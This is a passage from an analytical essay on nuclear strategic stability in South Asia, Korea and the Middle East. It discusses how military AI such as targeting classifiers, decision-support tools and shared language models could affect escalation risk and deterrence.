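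A rough calculation shows the logic. Suppose, with invented figures, that Indian leaders value a punitive strike on Pakistan as a gain of 5 and a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. If p is the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war, the strike looks worthwhile when

5 > p × 1,000, that is, when p is below 0.5 per cent.

Anything that makes nuclear war seem less likely, including safer arsenals and calmer leaders, also makes limited force seem less risky. Pakistan's short-range missiles have the opposite effect because they lead India to believe that the risk of nuclear escalation is high.

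S. Paul Kapur, another American political scientist, thinks Snyder's version gets South Asia wrong. Pakistan is weaker than India in conventional forces, so if nuclear use were almost impossible, India could answer a Pakistani provocation with its whole army. Pakistan can challenge India only because some danger of nuclear escalation remains. On this account, more nuclear stability would reduce violence. Some Indian writers make the same point when they say Pakistan wants "managed instability", a phrase Sethi uses. Pakistani officials reject the premise, and Akhtar insists the weapons exist to prevent a major Indian attack, not to shelter terrorists.

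### Kargil, Balakot and May 2025

In spring 1999, less than a year after the nuclear tests, Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied mountain heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control, and threatened the road that supplies Indian troops facing China. Pakistan said the men were Kashmiri militants, and kept saying so even after Indian intelligence intercepted calls between Pakistani generals that showed the army's involvement. India attacked uphill and used its air force, but ordered the pilots not to cross the line. On 30 May Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal". The Pakistani soldiers were gone by late July.

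Kargil supports the idea that nuclear weapons can encourage limited war, but it fits Kapur's argument better than Snyder's. Both arsenals were small and new, so Pakistan's generals could hardly have counted on a settled nuclear balance. Kargil also shows how badly a government can misjudge what its nuclear weapons will let it achieve. Pakistan expected foreign pressure on India, but President Clinton told Pakistan to withdraw, and even China advised a return to the earlier positions.

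In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. India then bombed what it called a terrorist camp near Balakot, well inside Pakistan, in its first air strike on the country since 1971. The next day Pakistani aircraft attacked targets on the Indian side and shot down a jet. Pakistan captured the pilot and soon returned him. This time the stronger state was using force below the nuclear threshold. Sethi thought this showed that India was willing to manipulate the risk of war, as Pakistan had done, and that stability was under greater strain now that both countries believed they could control the danger.

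The largest test came in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and struck alleged terrorist sites on 7 May. Over four days the two sides used missiles, drones and artillery, and on 10 May each hit the other's military bases. Nearly 70 people died in what Akhtar calls the worst fighting in almost three decades. One Indian target was the Nur Khan air base at Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

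The fighting stopped the same day, after American diplomacy and a call between senior officers from the two countries. India's government plays down the American role. Akhtar writes that, despite reports at the time, Pakistan did not convene its National Command Authority, the body that controls its nuclear weapons. She concludes that nuclear deterrence prevented a general war. Sood, too, thinks that leaders on both sides have managed escalation after the initial violence better than foreigners believe. Dawn's *India and Pakistan* (2025) warns that writers in both countries have picked facts to suit claims of victory.

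All three crises fit the claim that limited fighting can happen under nuclear cover. They are weaker evidence on whether that cover made fighting more likely, since India and Pakistan also fought before they had the bomb. They also count against the broadest claims for full-spectrum deterrence. Pakistani scenarios that Tasleem reviewed in 2016 treated Indian air strikes on the mainland as a failure of deterrence that could push Pakistan towards early nuclear deployment. India has since carried out such strikes twice, and Pakistan responded with conventional weapons. Nasr may have helped deter India from sending tanks into Pakistan, but so may the likely losses in a ground war.

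After the fighting, Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, said that India would respond to terrorism on its own terms, would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would treat governments that support terrorists the same as the terrorists themselves. Each crisis that ends safely gives Indian leaders grounds to lower their estimate of the risk of nuclear escalation. A lower estimate justifies a larger strike next time, which raises the actual risk. Pakistani commentators dispute that a safe ending shows the risk is low. *India's nuclear restraint is the real fiction*, published in The News, argues that four days of fighting do not prove that there is "space for war".

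Akhtar wants Pakistan to respond by strengthening its conventional forces, so that it can answer a limited attack without nuclear threats. In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command for its conventional missiles. This could widen the gap between a border clash and nuclear use, though it also gives both armies more conventional weapons to use against each other.

### What China changes

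India's stockpile of 190 warheads looks ample for deterring Pakistan but thinner beside China's 620, and India has to be able to retaliate against either. Submarine patrols help with that, so they should make the India-China pair more stable. But submarines have to carry their warheads on patrol, because they cannot fetch them from a depot after an attack. This year, for the first time, SIPRI counted Indian warheads as deployed, 12 in all. *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia* (Akram, 2026), by a former Pakistani ambassador, calls this a dangerous escalatory step that undermines regional stability. India's longer-range missiles and missile defences raise the same problem, since Pakistan cannot assume that India would use them only against China.

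Pakistan has made the reverse mistake of treating a rival's safety as a threat. In 2015 Kidwai said that the Shaheen III missile, with a range of 2,750 kilometres, had to reach India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands so that India could not gain a second-strike capability there. By the narrow definition of stability, Pakistan should want India to have that capability, because a secure India has less reason to fire early.

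In June 2020, 20 Indian soldiers died in a clash with Chinese troops on the border in Ladakh, yet Sood noted that neither side used nuclear rhetoric. He suggests that their matching no-first-use pledges may explain this, or that China may think it beneath its status to threaten India. The disputed land is also remote, and neither state faces terrorism sponsored by the other. But the two have no nuclear dialogue, in part because China will not recognise India as a nuclear-armed state. Sethi recommends that China, India and Pakistan formalise their low alert levels, though she doubts that China would agree unless the United States did the same.

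### What is known of AI in the two militaries

In 2020 SIPRI followed its Western volume on AI and nuclear risk with one on South Asia, edited by Petr Topychkanov. It covers how machine learning and autonomy might start an arms race and alter nuclear risk in the region. The book is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the spread of large language models and the drone fighting of 2025.

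India still says almost nothing officially about nuclear uses of AI. Saalman found that a 2018 defence task force report listed nuclear warfare among possible fields without giving details, and that a 2022 defence ministry survey of military AI did not contain the word "nuclear". Indian officials she interviewed for SIPRI's project in 2018 refused to discuss the subject. Official documents concentrate on border surveillance, terrorism and drones, although India has argued in UN talks for human judgement over autonomous weapons. Technical and industry sources suggest two uses, neither of which puts AI in a launch decision. Manufacturers reportedly use it in producing the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles, and the navy is reportedly building it into the management systems of its next warships, including nuclear vessels.

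The reports from the 2025 fighting are more striking but less reliable. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), two Pakistani researchers, write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that an Indian officer acknowledged using an AI targeting system with a claimed accuracy of 94 per cent. They infer that one strike in seventeen might be wrong, but this would follow only if the figure measures how often the system picks the right target and nobody checks its suggestions. India has not explained what the figure measures. They also report that someone circulated AI-generated audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. At least as little is known about Pakistan's own military AI. Its air force opened a centre for AI in 2020, while its diplomats warn the UN that AI in nuclear systems could cause miscalculation.

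In the absence of official detail, Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, works from what the technology might do. She identifies four ways in which AI could weaken deterrence:

1. It could help an enemy find and target mobile missiles and submarines, so that a state fears for its ability to retaliate and keeps its weapons on higher alert.
2. It could weaken confidence in NC3, through cyberattacks or through fabrications such as a fake video of a leader making a nuclear threat. (Sethi includes code-breaking by quantum computers, which is really a separate technology.)
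3. It could speed up military operations and leave less time for diplomacy. Kennedy chose a blockade in the Cuban missile crisis partly because it bought time.
4. It could make a rival seem able to win. Sethi cites a RAND finding that AI may be dangerous because it "works just well enough to feed uncertainty".

She argues that no attacker could ever be certain of destroying every weapon, however good its AI. That is a strong argument against a planned first strike, but it is less reassuring in South Asia, where a nuclear war would more likely grow out of a limited war.

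### A drone campaign near the launchers

Suppose terrorists kill 60 people in an Indian city and India decides on a week of drone strikes. It plans to hit militant camps and the conventional rocket launchers that Pakistan might use to retaliate, but not nuclear forces. Pakistan expects an attack and sends its launchers out of their garrisons. Some of them can fire either conventional or nuclear warheads, and the nuclear warheads are still in storage.

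Suppose an Indian image classifier searches satellite and drone pictures of an area containing 20 conventional launchers, 10 dual-capable ones and 1,000 lorries. It finds nine launchers in ten and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the lorries, so it reports 18 conventional launchers, 9 dual-capable ones and 20 lorries. Analysts discard the lorries, but if they cannot tell the two kinds of launcher apart, one strike in three will hit a dual-capable launcher.

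Better software would only partly solve the problem. If it labelled each launcher correctly 94 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, the chance of mislabelling at least one of the nine dual-capable launchers as conventional would still be about 43 per cent (1 − 0.94⁹). A drone could then destroy that launcher while other drones circled nearby.

Pakistani commanders know what they have lost but not why, and they may conclude that India is hunting their nuclear force under cover of a counterterrorist operation. They move the remaining launchers and bring warheads out of storage, perhaps authorizing local officers to fire the short-range missiles. Indian software detects convoys leaving a depot and reports that Pakistan is preparing to use nuclear weapons. India must then decide whether to bomb the convoys with conventional weapons, which its no-first-use pledge does not forbid.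 Pakistan, expecting this, must decide whether to use the missiles before it loses them.

The familiar concepts would not all alert an analyst to this danger.

| Concept | What an analyst would see |
|---|---|
| Second-strike capability | Almost no change; Pakistan has lost one launcher and no warheads |
| Arms race stability | Nothing during the week; perhaps new launchers in later years |
| Stability-instability paradox | Why India thought the campaign was safe, but not where it goes wrong |
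| Crisis stability | Danger once Pakistan fears for its nuclear force and starts moving warheads |
| Entanglement | Danger from the start, when both kinds of launcher enter the same search area |

Ellsberg's formula gives a late and incomplete warning. The campaign raises q, Pakistan's estimate of the chance of a disarming attack, but an all-out strike on India would still bring ruin, so by the formula Pakistan should wait. The formula also leaves out the choice Pakistan faces, which is whether to fire one small weapon at an Indian force. Entanglement is more useful here because an analyst can check, before anyone fires, which launchers share roads, garrisons and search areas.

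Each step could happen without AI. Human analysts also confuse launchers, and India hit a target near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters in 2025, though no nuclear crisis followed. But the software finds more launchers in less time, which gives India more chances to hit the wrong one. It might also reduce the danger if India trained it to recognise dual-capable launchers and avoid them.

India and Pakistan have a modest precedent for putting targets off limits. Under a 1988 agreement, they promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. They did so even in 2002, during a standoff that involved nearly a million soldiers. A similar list of mobile launchers would help an attacker at first and be out of date within hours. India could instead tell Pakistan that its drones will stay out of certain areas around nuclear garrisons, but Pakistan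 would then have a good reason to park its conventional rockets there.

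## North Korea and Israel, where stability is not the governing idea

Indian and Pakistani officials both talk about stability, though they disagree about what would make their rivalry stable. North Korea's leaders talk instead about deterrence and survival, and Israel's do not discuss their nuclear weapons at all. A relationship between rivals can be stable or unstable whether or not their leaders use the word. An essay from INSS, a research institute in Tel Aviv, claims that Israeli strategists have thought about stability since the state was founded, without using the term, as part of a wider worry about threats to the country's existence.

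### North Korea's law on automatic retaliation

SIPRI estimates that North Korea has about 60 warheads. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, gives a range of 60 to 100 and estimates that the country can make enough material for 7 to 18 more each year. South Korea has a far larger economy, a modern air force and the backing of the American nuclear arsenal. Han thinks North Korea wants its intercontinental missiles to make the United States hesitate before joining a Korean war, while its shorter-range nuclear weapons threaten airbases, ports and command posts in the South. North Korean units rehearse such strikes.

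This force has one commander, Kim Jong Un, so an enemy might try to disable it by killing him. In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law meant to keep that from working. It gives Kim "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. If an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance.

The same law allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons if it judges that an attack on its leadership, even a conventional one, is imminent, or if it needs to seize the initiative in a war. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* contrasts this with the 2013 law, which focused on deterring and responding to attack by a nuclear state.

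"Automatically" need not mean that a machine fires the missiles. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), from a Washington website on North Korea, compares five ways for Kim to make sure that an order goes out if he cannot give it:

- He could record an order beforehand.
- He could name a line of successors.
- He could let officers settle the details of a strike he has already ordered.
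- He could give them conditional authority to launch.
- He could give that authority only to units with short-range weapons.

The analysts think the law comes closest to the recorded order. Such an order suits a ruler who distrusts his generals and does not want a rival with a claim to succeed him. But nobody would be expected to reconsider it, and it would probably send every available missile at targets chosen in peacetime.

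South Korean defence analyst Lee Sangkyu thinks the clause resembles the Soviet Perimeter system and expects North Korea to try to build something similar in the long term (APLN, *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*). The law also creates a body of officials, appointed by Kim, to help him make and carry out decisions about nuclear weapons. 38 North takes this as a sign that people would remain involved.

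North Korea revised its constitution this year, adding to Article 89 that Kim "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) interprets this as a move towards decentralised command, because mobile units hiding in remote areas may lose contact with the capital. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it highly probable that the article only publicises existing wartime plans. The word "may" supports 38 North's more cautious reading, since it leaves the choice with Kim.

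Some observers trace the change to the Israeli strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. "Iran was the wake-up call," said Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, in The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*. North Korea's parliament did meet to amend the constitution the following month, but the automatic clause, which the newspaper presents as a revision, dates from 2022. 38 North also thinks the text combines amendments from several sessions since 2021. The killing may explain why Pyongyang wanted to publicize the policy, but the policy already existed.

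### Why both sides might act early

South Korea has no nuclear weapons and plans to counter a nuclear attack with three conventional programmes. Under Kill Chain, its forces would destroy North Korean missiles and command posts if they believed an attack was imminent. Missile defences would try to stop whatever North Korea still launched. Under Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, South Korea would strike the North's leadership and main military facilities. Lee thinks North Korea wrote the automatic clause to deter the retaliation plan.

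The first-strike threshold, the ratio of Lr to Ls, shows how tempting a first strike is for the alliance. Suppose, with invented figures, that North Korea has 40 nuclear missiles ready and that allied defences stop half of those it fires. If North Korea shoots first, 20 arrive. If the allies strike first and destroy 80 per cent, 8 are left and 4 arrive. If only nuclear damage counts and every warhead is treated as equally bad, the allied threshold is 4 / 20, or 0.2. If killing Kim also kept three-quarters of the surviving missiles from receiving an order, only one would arrive and the threshold would fall to 0.05.

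If the allies believe in the automatic clause, the threshold returns to 0.2, because killing Kim no longer helps them. Hiding the missiles better would raise it further. If an allied strike destroyed only 40 per cent of the missiles, 24 would be left, 12 would arrive, and the threshold would be 0.6.

For Kim, an allied first strike would mean losing his weapons and probably his life, so let his Ls be 100. If he were sure that the United States would destroy his regime after any nuclear use, his Lr would also be 100, and firing first would gain him nothing. But if he saw an even chance that the threat to American cities would make Washington stop short of destroying his regime, leaving him with a loss of 20, his expected loss would be 60 and his threshold 0.6. North Korea's long-range missiles therefore make Kim more willing to strike first with his short-range ones, as Han's account implies.

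Each side's precautions also raise the other's estimate of q. When North Korea sends launchers into the countryside to protect them, South Korean officers may see the start of an attack, which Kill Chain is meant to pre-empt. Lee describes North Korea's early warning as weak, so Kim would have to judge an allied attack from indirect signs such as aircraft movements. American and South Korean forces have rehearsed strikes on North Korea's leadership, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. Such a rehearsal might look much like a real attack to Pyongyang.

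Supporters of Kill Chain can answer that a threat to Kim himself may deter him better than a threat to his soldiers, and that destroying even a few launchers could save a city if an attack were coming. This is a good argument for having the weapons but a weaker one for firing them on suspicion, because the benefit depends on the warning being right, and a mistaken strike would start the nuclear war it was meant to prevent.

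The theory also implies that a North Korean force safe from attack would make a crisis less dangerous, though few people in Seoul would welcome that conclusion. The Institute for the Study of War raises the main objection, that a more secure North Korea might feel free to provoke the South more often. Pakistan's neighbours make the same complaint about Pakistan. Washington has another reason not to seek mutual vulnerability with North Korea. Its official aim is still to remove the country's weapons, and promising to leave them safe would amount to accepting them.

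South Korea is improving its ability to find and hit launchers. Its defence ministry wants to deploy new surveillance drones and long-range interceptors about a year early, between late 2027 and 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Defense ministry seeks 8.2% budget increase for 2027 amid OPCON transition* (2026). The government also wants to take over wartime command of its forces from the United States by 2030. Seoul would then have more say over when to act, although it would still rely on American nuclear weapons if a war went badly.

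### Israeli opacity

Israel has followed a policy of nuclear ambiguity, also called opacity, since 1969. Its governments neither confirm nor deny having nuclear weapons, and they repeat that Israel will not be the first to introduce them to the Middle East. The policy began with a private understanding between Prime Minister Golda Meir and President Richard Nixon that Israel would not test or announce a weapon and the United States would stop pressing it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

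No other state in the region is known to have nuclear weapons, so none could answer an Israeli first strike with a nuclear one, and there is no mutual vulnerability. Israel has tried to keep it that way by force, bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007.

Ellsberg's formula can describe this policy if its terms are redefined. Let q be the chance that a hostile state will eventually build nuclear weapons and use them on Israel. Let Ls be the loss from that attack, say 1,000, and Lr the loss from conventional retaliation if Israel bombs the programme now, say 20. Bombing is then the better choice if q is above 2 per cent. Once the rival has a few bombs that would survive an Israeli strike, Lr might be 500 and the threshold 50 per cent. Israel therefore feels the most pressure to act just before a rival succeeds.

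Because the stakes are so unequal, the formula would justify a war on almost any suspicion, which is a reason to distrust it. It also leaves out negotiation and treats q as fixed, even though bombing might persuade the target that only a nuclear weapon will keep it safe.

### Landau's argument and the wars with Iran

In the American idea of stability, openness is useful because it lets each side see that the other could not disarm it and does not expect to be disarmed. Emily Landau, an arms control specialist at INSS, argues that transparency may not serve stability in the Middle East. Her chapter, "Strategic Stability in the Middle East: Through the Transparency Lens", appears in *The End of Strategic Stability?*, a 2018 book edited by Stulberg and Rubin.

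Much about the region supports her argument. An Israeli announcement could not reassure anyone about a nuclear balance, because none exists. It could embarrass Arab governments that have learned to live with an unacknowledged arsenal, and strengthen officials in those governments who want a matching one. Openness reassures rivals who accept each other's existence and want to avoid war, but Iran's leaders have long refused to accept Israel's.

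Opacity has drawbacks too. Outsiders cannot tell what would lead Israel to use its weapons or how safe its command system is, and everyone in the region already believes that the weapons exist, so silence may calm people less than defenders of the policy suppose. Israel could take some steps toward arms control without ending its opacity. *Israel’s nuclear posture and its position on arms control and disarmament* suggests that Israel ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests, which it has signed. The same chapter explains that larger steps are distant because Israel supports a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction only after it has made peace with every state in the region and that peace has lasted.

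In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In the second war, this year, Israel killed Khamenei and about 40 senior Iranian officers, according to Bulin's *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*. The wars have given critics of Israel's nuclear ambiguity a new opportunity to make their case. Beres (2026), in *How Israel's Shift from 'Deliberate Ambiguity' to 'Selective Disclosure'*, wants Israel to end the policy in planned stages. JURIST's *Iran, Israel, and the Risks of Nuclear War* (2026) makes a similar case and warns that in a future war Israel could threaten to use nuclear weapons against an Iran that has none, or Iran could turn to North Korea or Pakistan for help.

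If Israel had declared its nuclear arsenal, Iran would probably still have fired hundreds of missiles at it in 2024 and 2025, because nobody expects a state to answer conventional missiles with a nuclear strike unless its survival is in doubt. Beres is right that a threat works only if the enemy believes it, but openly declared weapons did not stop Ukraine from attacking Russian bombers or Pakistan from striking Indian bases.

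The wars matter more for Iran's transparency than for Israel's. International inspectors had been monitoring the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow when the bombs fell. Inspection did not protect the plants, and other governments with something to hide may conclude that openness only helps an attacker. Iran then restricted the inspectors' access, so Israel now has less evidence for its estimate of q. Landau's scepticism about openness therefore needs a limit. Israel's silence about an arsenal that everyone assumes it has may be tolerable, but uncertainty about whether Iran is building one gives Israel a reason to strike again.

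### What is documented about AI

At this year's party congress, Kim ordered the development of AI for national defence, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In 2025, North Korean state media reported that he had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. No public source shows AI in North Korea's nuclear command system. The automatic-launch clause is not evidence of it, because a recorded order and a radio would be enough to carry it out. Nazir and Imtiaz write that outsiders know almost nothing about North Korean decision-making. They also cite a study that chose a crisis between the United States and North Korea as a scenario because the two have few ways to communicate, which would make AI-generated falsehoods hard to correct.

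Much more is public about South Korea, whose AI matters here because of Kill Chain. The Korea Times' *Arms agency to accelerate development of nuclear-powered subs, AI-driven combat systems* (2026) reports that the country's arms agency plans to develop AI chips for guided missiles, buy AI-based combat systems and advance a second military spy satellite project. If these help South Korea find launchers, they will lower the allied threshold for striking first.

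Israel has used AI in war on a large scale. Its Gospel system suggested buildings to bomb in Gaza, and Lavender marked people as suspected militants. Nazir and Imtiaz write that the two systems produced targets faster than human analysts could independently verify them. The Israeli military has disputed such accounts, saying that its software helps analysts, who must check each target themselves. Neither system is evidence that Israel uses AI in its nuclear forces, and no public source documents such use. Researchers have also studied this region less. For *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, SIPRI held regional workshops on Europe, East Asia and South Asia, but none on the Middle East.

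### Whether the concept still fits

The narrow concept of strategic stability applies to the Korean peninsula if analysts count the leader as part of the force that has to survive. By that measure the relationship is badly unstable, because both sides can gain by firing first and North Korea has reason to keep building weapons. Neither government aims at stability, which explains why the relationship is unstable but is no reason to drop the concept.

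The concept fits Israel less well. Crisis stability and arms race stability describe relations between two nuclear forces, and the Middle East has only one. Analysts could redefine stability as the absence of pressure to wage preventive war, but the surest way to remove that pressure would be for every other state in the region to give up the nuclear option while Israel kept its weapons. Iran's government would not call that stability, and Egypt has opposed that arrangement for decades. If a second state in the region acquired nuclear weapons, the ordinary concept would apply immediately. The early years would probably be the most dangerous, because the new force would be small and vulnerable, and Israel might still think it could destroy all of it.

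## What it means for nuclear powers to share AI technology

The nine nuclear powers have different ideas of stability, but many of them use similar AI. A programmer in Islamabad can read the same research papers as one in Beijing and download many of the same models. "Sharing" AI can mean several different things, and the risks depend on the kind of sharing.

### Three ways to share

States may end up with the same technology without any agreement between governments, because they developed it in parallel or used models and chips that companies offer to everyone. No government can easily end this kind of sharing. Saalman documents the use of language models in both China and the United States. The PLA uses models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes many of its models for anyone to download, for tasks outside combat, while American national laboratories use OpenAI's. Chinese military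 researchers have also connected an experimental system to two commercial models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. These are different products, but large language models learn in much the same way from much the same kind of text, so they probably share many weaknesses.

A state may also sell or give AI to another. Saalman's example is the French-built Rafale, a fighter that can carry India's nuclear bombs. She writes that the F3-R version, which India received by 2022, includes an AI accelerator called cortAIx from the French company Thales, but this is doubtful. CortAIx is Thales's in-house AI programme, and its product for the Rafale is software in a targeting pod called TALIOS, which picks out possible targets in camera images and shows them to the pilot. Defense Mirror's *Rafale Jet to Detect Targets 100 Times Faster* reports that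 Thales won the contract for this software in December 2023 and expected it to enter service in 2026 with a later version of the aircraft, the F4.3. The Aviationist's *Thales TALIOS Targeting Pod Receives AI Upgrade* (2024) also gives 2026 for the first French aircraft. India's Rafales therefore cannot have had the software on delivery, and nothing public shows that France has added it since. Forecast International's *The TALIOS Targeting Pod* (2026) reports that it is unconfirmed whether the 26 naval Rafales India ordered in 2025 will carry the pod.

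If France sold India the software, it would keep some control over it, because Thales would write the updates and know what the program tends to miss. Thales trained the software partly on classified French military data, which an Indian buyer would presumably not see. Nvidia's chip sales to China are a firmer example of a transfer, although the American government only licenses them.

Rivals may also exchange ways of making a dangerous technology safer. The usual precedent is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. American officials described the idea publicly, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage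 with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the case as a reason to help competitors improve safety out of self-interest, and as evidence that existing relationships between experts make later cooperation possible.

Later exchanges with China have mostly dealt with nuclear security, which means keeping nuclear materials and facilities safe from theft and terrorism. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how a Stanford University centre worked with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020, partly on protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism. The American and Chinese governments had also opened a joint training centre near Beijing. According to NTI (2026), an American organisation, strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security. NTI helped hold an unofficial meeting of experts at the training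 centre in July.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied why some of these exchanges succeeded and others failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Ding found the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides important. An official can explain the idea of a coded lock without revealing how a warhead works, but more complex devices require experts to work closely together, and in doing so each side may give away secrets.

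AI looks more like the complex devices. A lock makes a weapon harder to misuse without making it more destructive, but a method that stops a program from mistaking lorries for missile launchers also makes it better at finding launchers. RAND therefore suggests that Washington might do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting with China than to help it with the technology itself. Hatz also describes a model of technology races, by Stafford and colleagues, in which spending on safety sometimes raises the overall risk because it encourages rivals to deploy immature systems sooner. No nuclear rivals are publicly known to have exchanged a technical safety method for military AI.

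### The case for keeping the old concepts

Strategists developed the main concepts of stability decades before any of this software existed. An argument that the concepts still work has three premises:

1. Concepts such as second-strike capability and crisis stability are about what a technology does to a state's ability to retaliate, to the time its leaders have and to their judgement. They are not about what the technology is.
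2. AI affects nuclear relations by changing those same things.
3. How much AI changes them, and in which direction, depends on each state's arsenal, geography and nuclear posture.

If all three hold, analysts can assess AI with existing concepts and should expect the same program to stabilize one relationship and destabilize another.

Ellsberg used this reasoning to argue against exposed missiles in Europe. The Soviet and American governments did name particular weapons in their 1990 statement, but they did so because those weapons create an incentive to fire first.

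### The AI balance and unequal access

For a government that counts the balance of technology as part of stability, as Russia does in its wide concept, effects are not all that matters. Some American thinking also goes beyond the narrow sense of stability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) defines stability as a situation in which two or more countries perceive a stable balance of power, including capabilities and intentions, so that nobody needs to start or escalate a war unless they mean to. Horowitz is a political scientist who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. On his definition, a large enough American lead in AI could count as destabilising if China believed it had upset the balance.

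A defender of the narrow concepts of strategic stability could argue that a lead in AI matters when it produces something like better sensors or a quicker conventional victory, and that analysts can judge those products by their effects. Ellsberg's formula covers even the conventional victory, because a government that expects to lose a war places less value on waiting. But this argument leaves out prestige and a general fear of falling behind. Chinese or Russian officials could accept that their retaliatory forces are safe and still regard an American lead as a threat.

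The AI balance is also very uneven. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced one that China could buy under licence. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he added that China had ordered few while building its own industry, which he called "probably many years behind". Four days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened the rules again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent was defending his government's policy, so he may have overstated China's lag. He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, so Washington too treats the AI balance as a matter of security.

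Access to models is more equal than access to chips, because anyone who has downloaded a published model can keep and adapt it. How much the chips matter depends on the task. Training a large model, or searching satellite images of a whole country every day, takes a data centre. A program that recognises vehicles may need far less computing power, and Thales runs its own in a pod carried by an aircraft. So Pakistan might match India in recognising a launcher in a photograph but fall far behind in the number of photographs it can search.

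Two states can have the same AI model and very different abilities to use it, so calling the model "shared" can be misleading. This inequality is a poor reason to abandon the old concepts of strategic stability, which strategists have always applied to unequal forces. Wohlstetter, for example, asked how many of ten bombers would survive against a much larger arsenal.

### How AI outside nuclear forces reaches them

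The premise that AI affects strategic stability through retaliation, time and judgement needs evidence about actual military uses. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 SIPRI paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, examines how AI in conventional forces could lead to nuclear war. It concentrates on decision-support systems and on weapons and sensors that can threaten nuclear forces. It does not cover AI in nuclear command systems or in nuclear weapons such as Russia's Poseidon, an underwater drone.

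Some decision-support systems describe a situation, some predict what will happen next, and some recommend an action. Even a system that only describes can influence a commander through its choice of words or the way it displays information. Users may also accept its output without checking it, a habit called automation bias. A system can predict where a missile will land because the missile obeys physical laws, but an enemy's intentions are much harder to predict. Language models have improved a great deal, but this difficulty remains because no one can give a model many examples of nuclear crises labeled with the leaders' true intentions.

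Errors and biases of this kind change q, a government's estimate of the chance of attack, even if the software is not connected to a nuclear weapon. Faster conventional operations also leave leaders less time to correct the estimate.

Conventional weapons with AI can more directly affect the ability to retaliate. The SIPRI researchers cite Ukraine's use of AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. They also describe a hypothetical AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker may want only to disrupt a conventional campaign, but the victim may respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Analysts described this problem, known as entanglement, long before AI. AI adds speed, reach and perhaps a greater belief on both sides that such attacks will work.

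Chernavskikh and Palayer ask whether AI creates new nuclear risks, makes old ones worse or changes the nature of escalation. They leave the question open, and they analyze possible paths to nuclear use without estimating how likely any of them is. But in nearly every path they describe, AI makes a familiar danger worse, which supports the premise.

The strongest objection is that analysts cannot observe what a rival's software can do. Satellite photographs don't show it, and an update can change overnight what a drone recognises. Hatz found this difficulty throughout the research on possible AI agreements. Baker, whom she reviews, thinks verification might be manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. Others point out that chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect than uranium.

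Crisis stability means the same thing when analysts cannot see a rival's software, but it is harder to estimate. Governments had this problem before AI, since no inspector could examine how Soviet officers would interpret a warning. The damage to arms race stability is greater. Treaties such as New START restrained competition by setting limits that each side could check, and nobody knows how to write such a limit for a program that finds launchers.

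### One fault in several states

A common fault is an error that appears in several states' systems at once because the systems have a common origin, such as the same published model, training data or chip. Strategists usually think of a false alarm as one country's mistake, which the normal behaviour of the other country's forces may help it to recognise. Chernavskikh and Palayer discuss flawed systems but not a flaw that rivals have in common.

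Suppose Indian and Pakistani intelligence officers use the same downloaded model to check whether social media videos are genuine, and the model fails to detect a certain kind of forgery. During a crisis, someone posts forged videos of both countries' launchers moving towards the border. Each intelligence service reports that the other country is mobilising. Each government then sends some launchers out of their bases as a precaution, which gives the other real evidence to support its false report.

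Schelling's theory of reciprocal fear describes what happens after the error, but like Ellsberg's theory, it does not cover the case where both sides' mistakes come from one source. Analysts could add that case to the existing theories by assuming that both estimates of q may rise at once without any cause in the outside world. Governments have also shared mistakes without AI, for example when two of them believed the same false news report. A widely used model could make shared mistakes more frequent, and officials who thought their software was independent of their rival's might not look for them.

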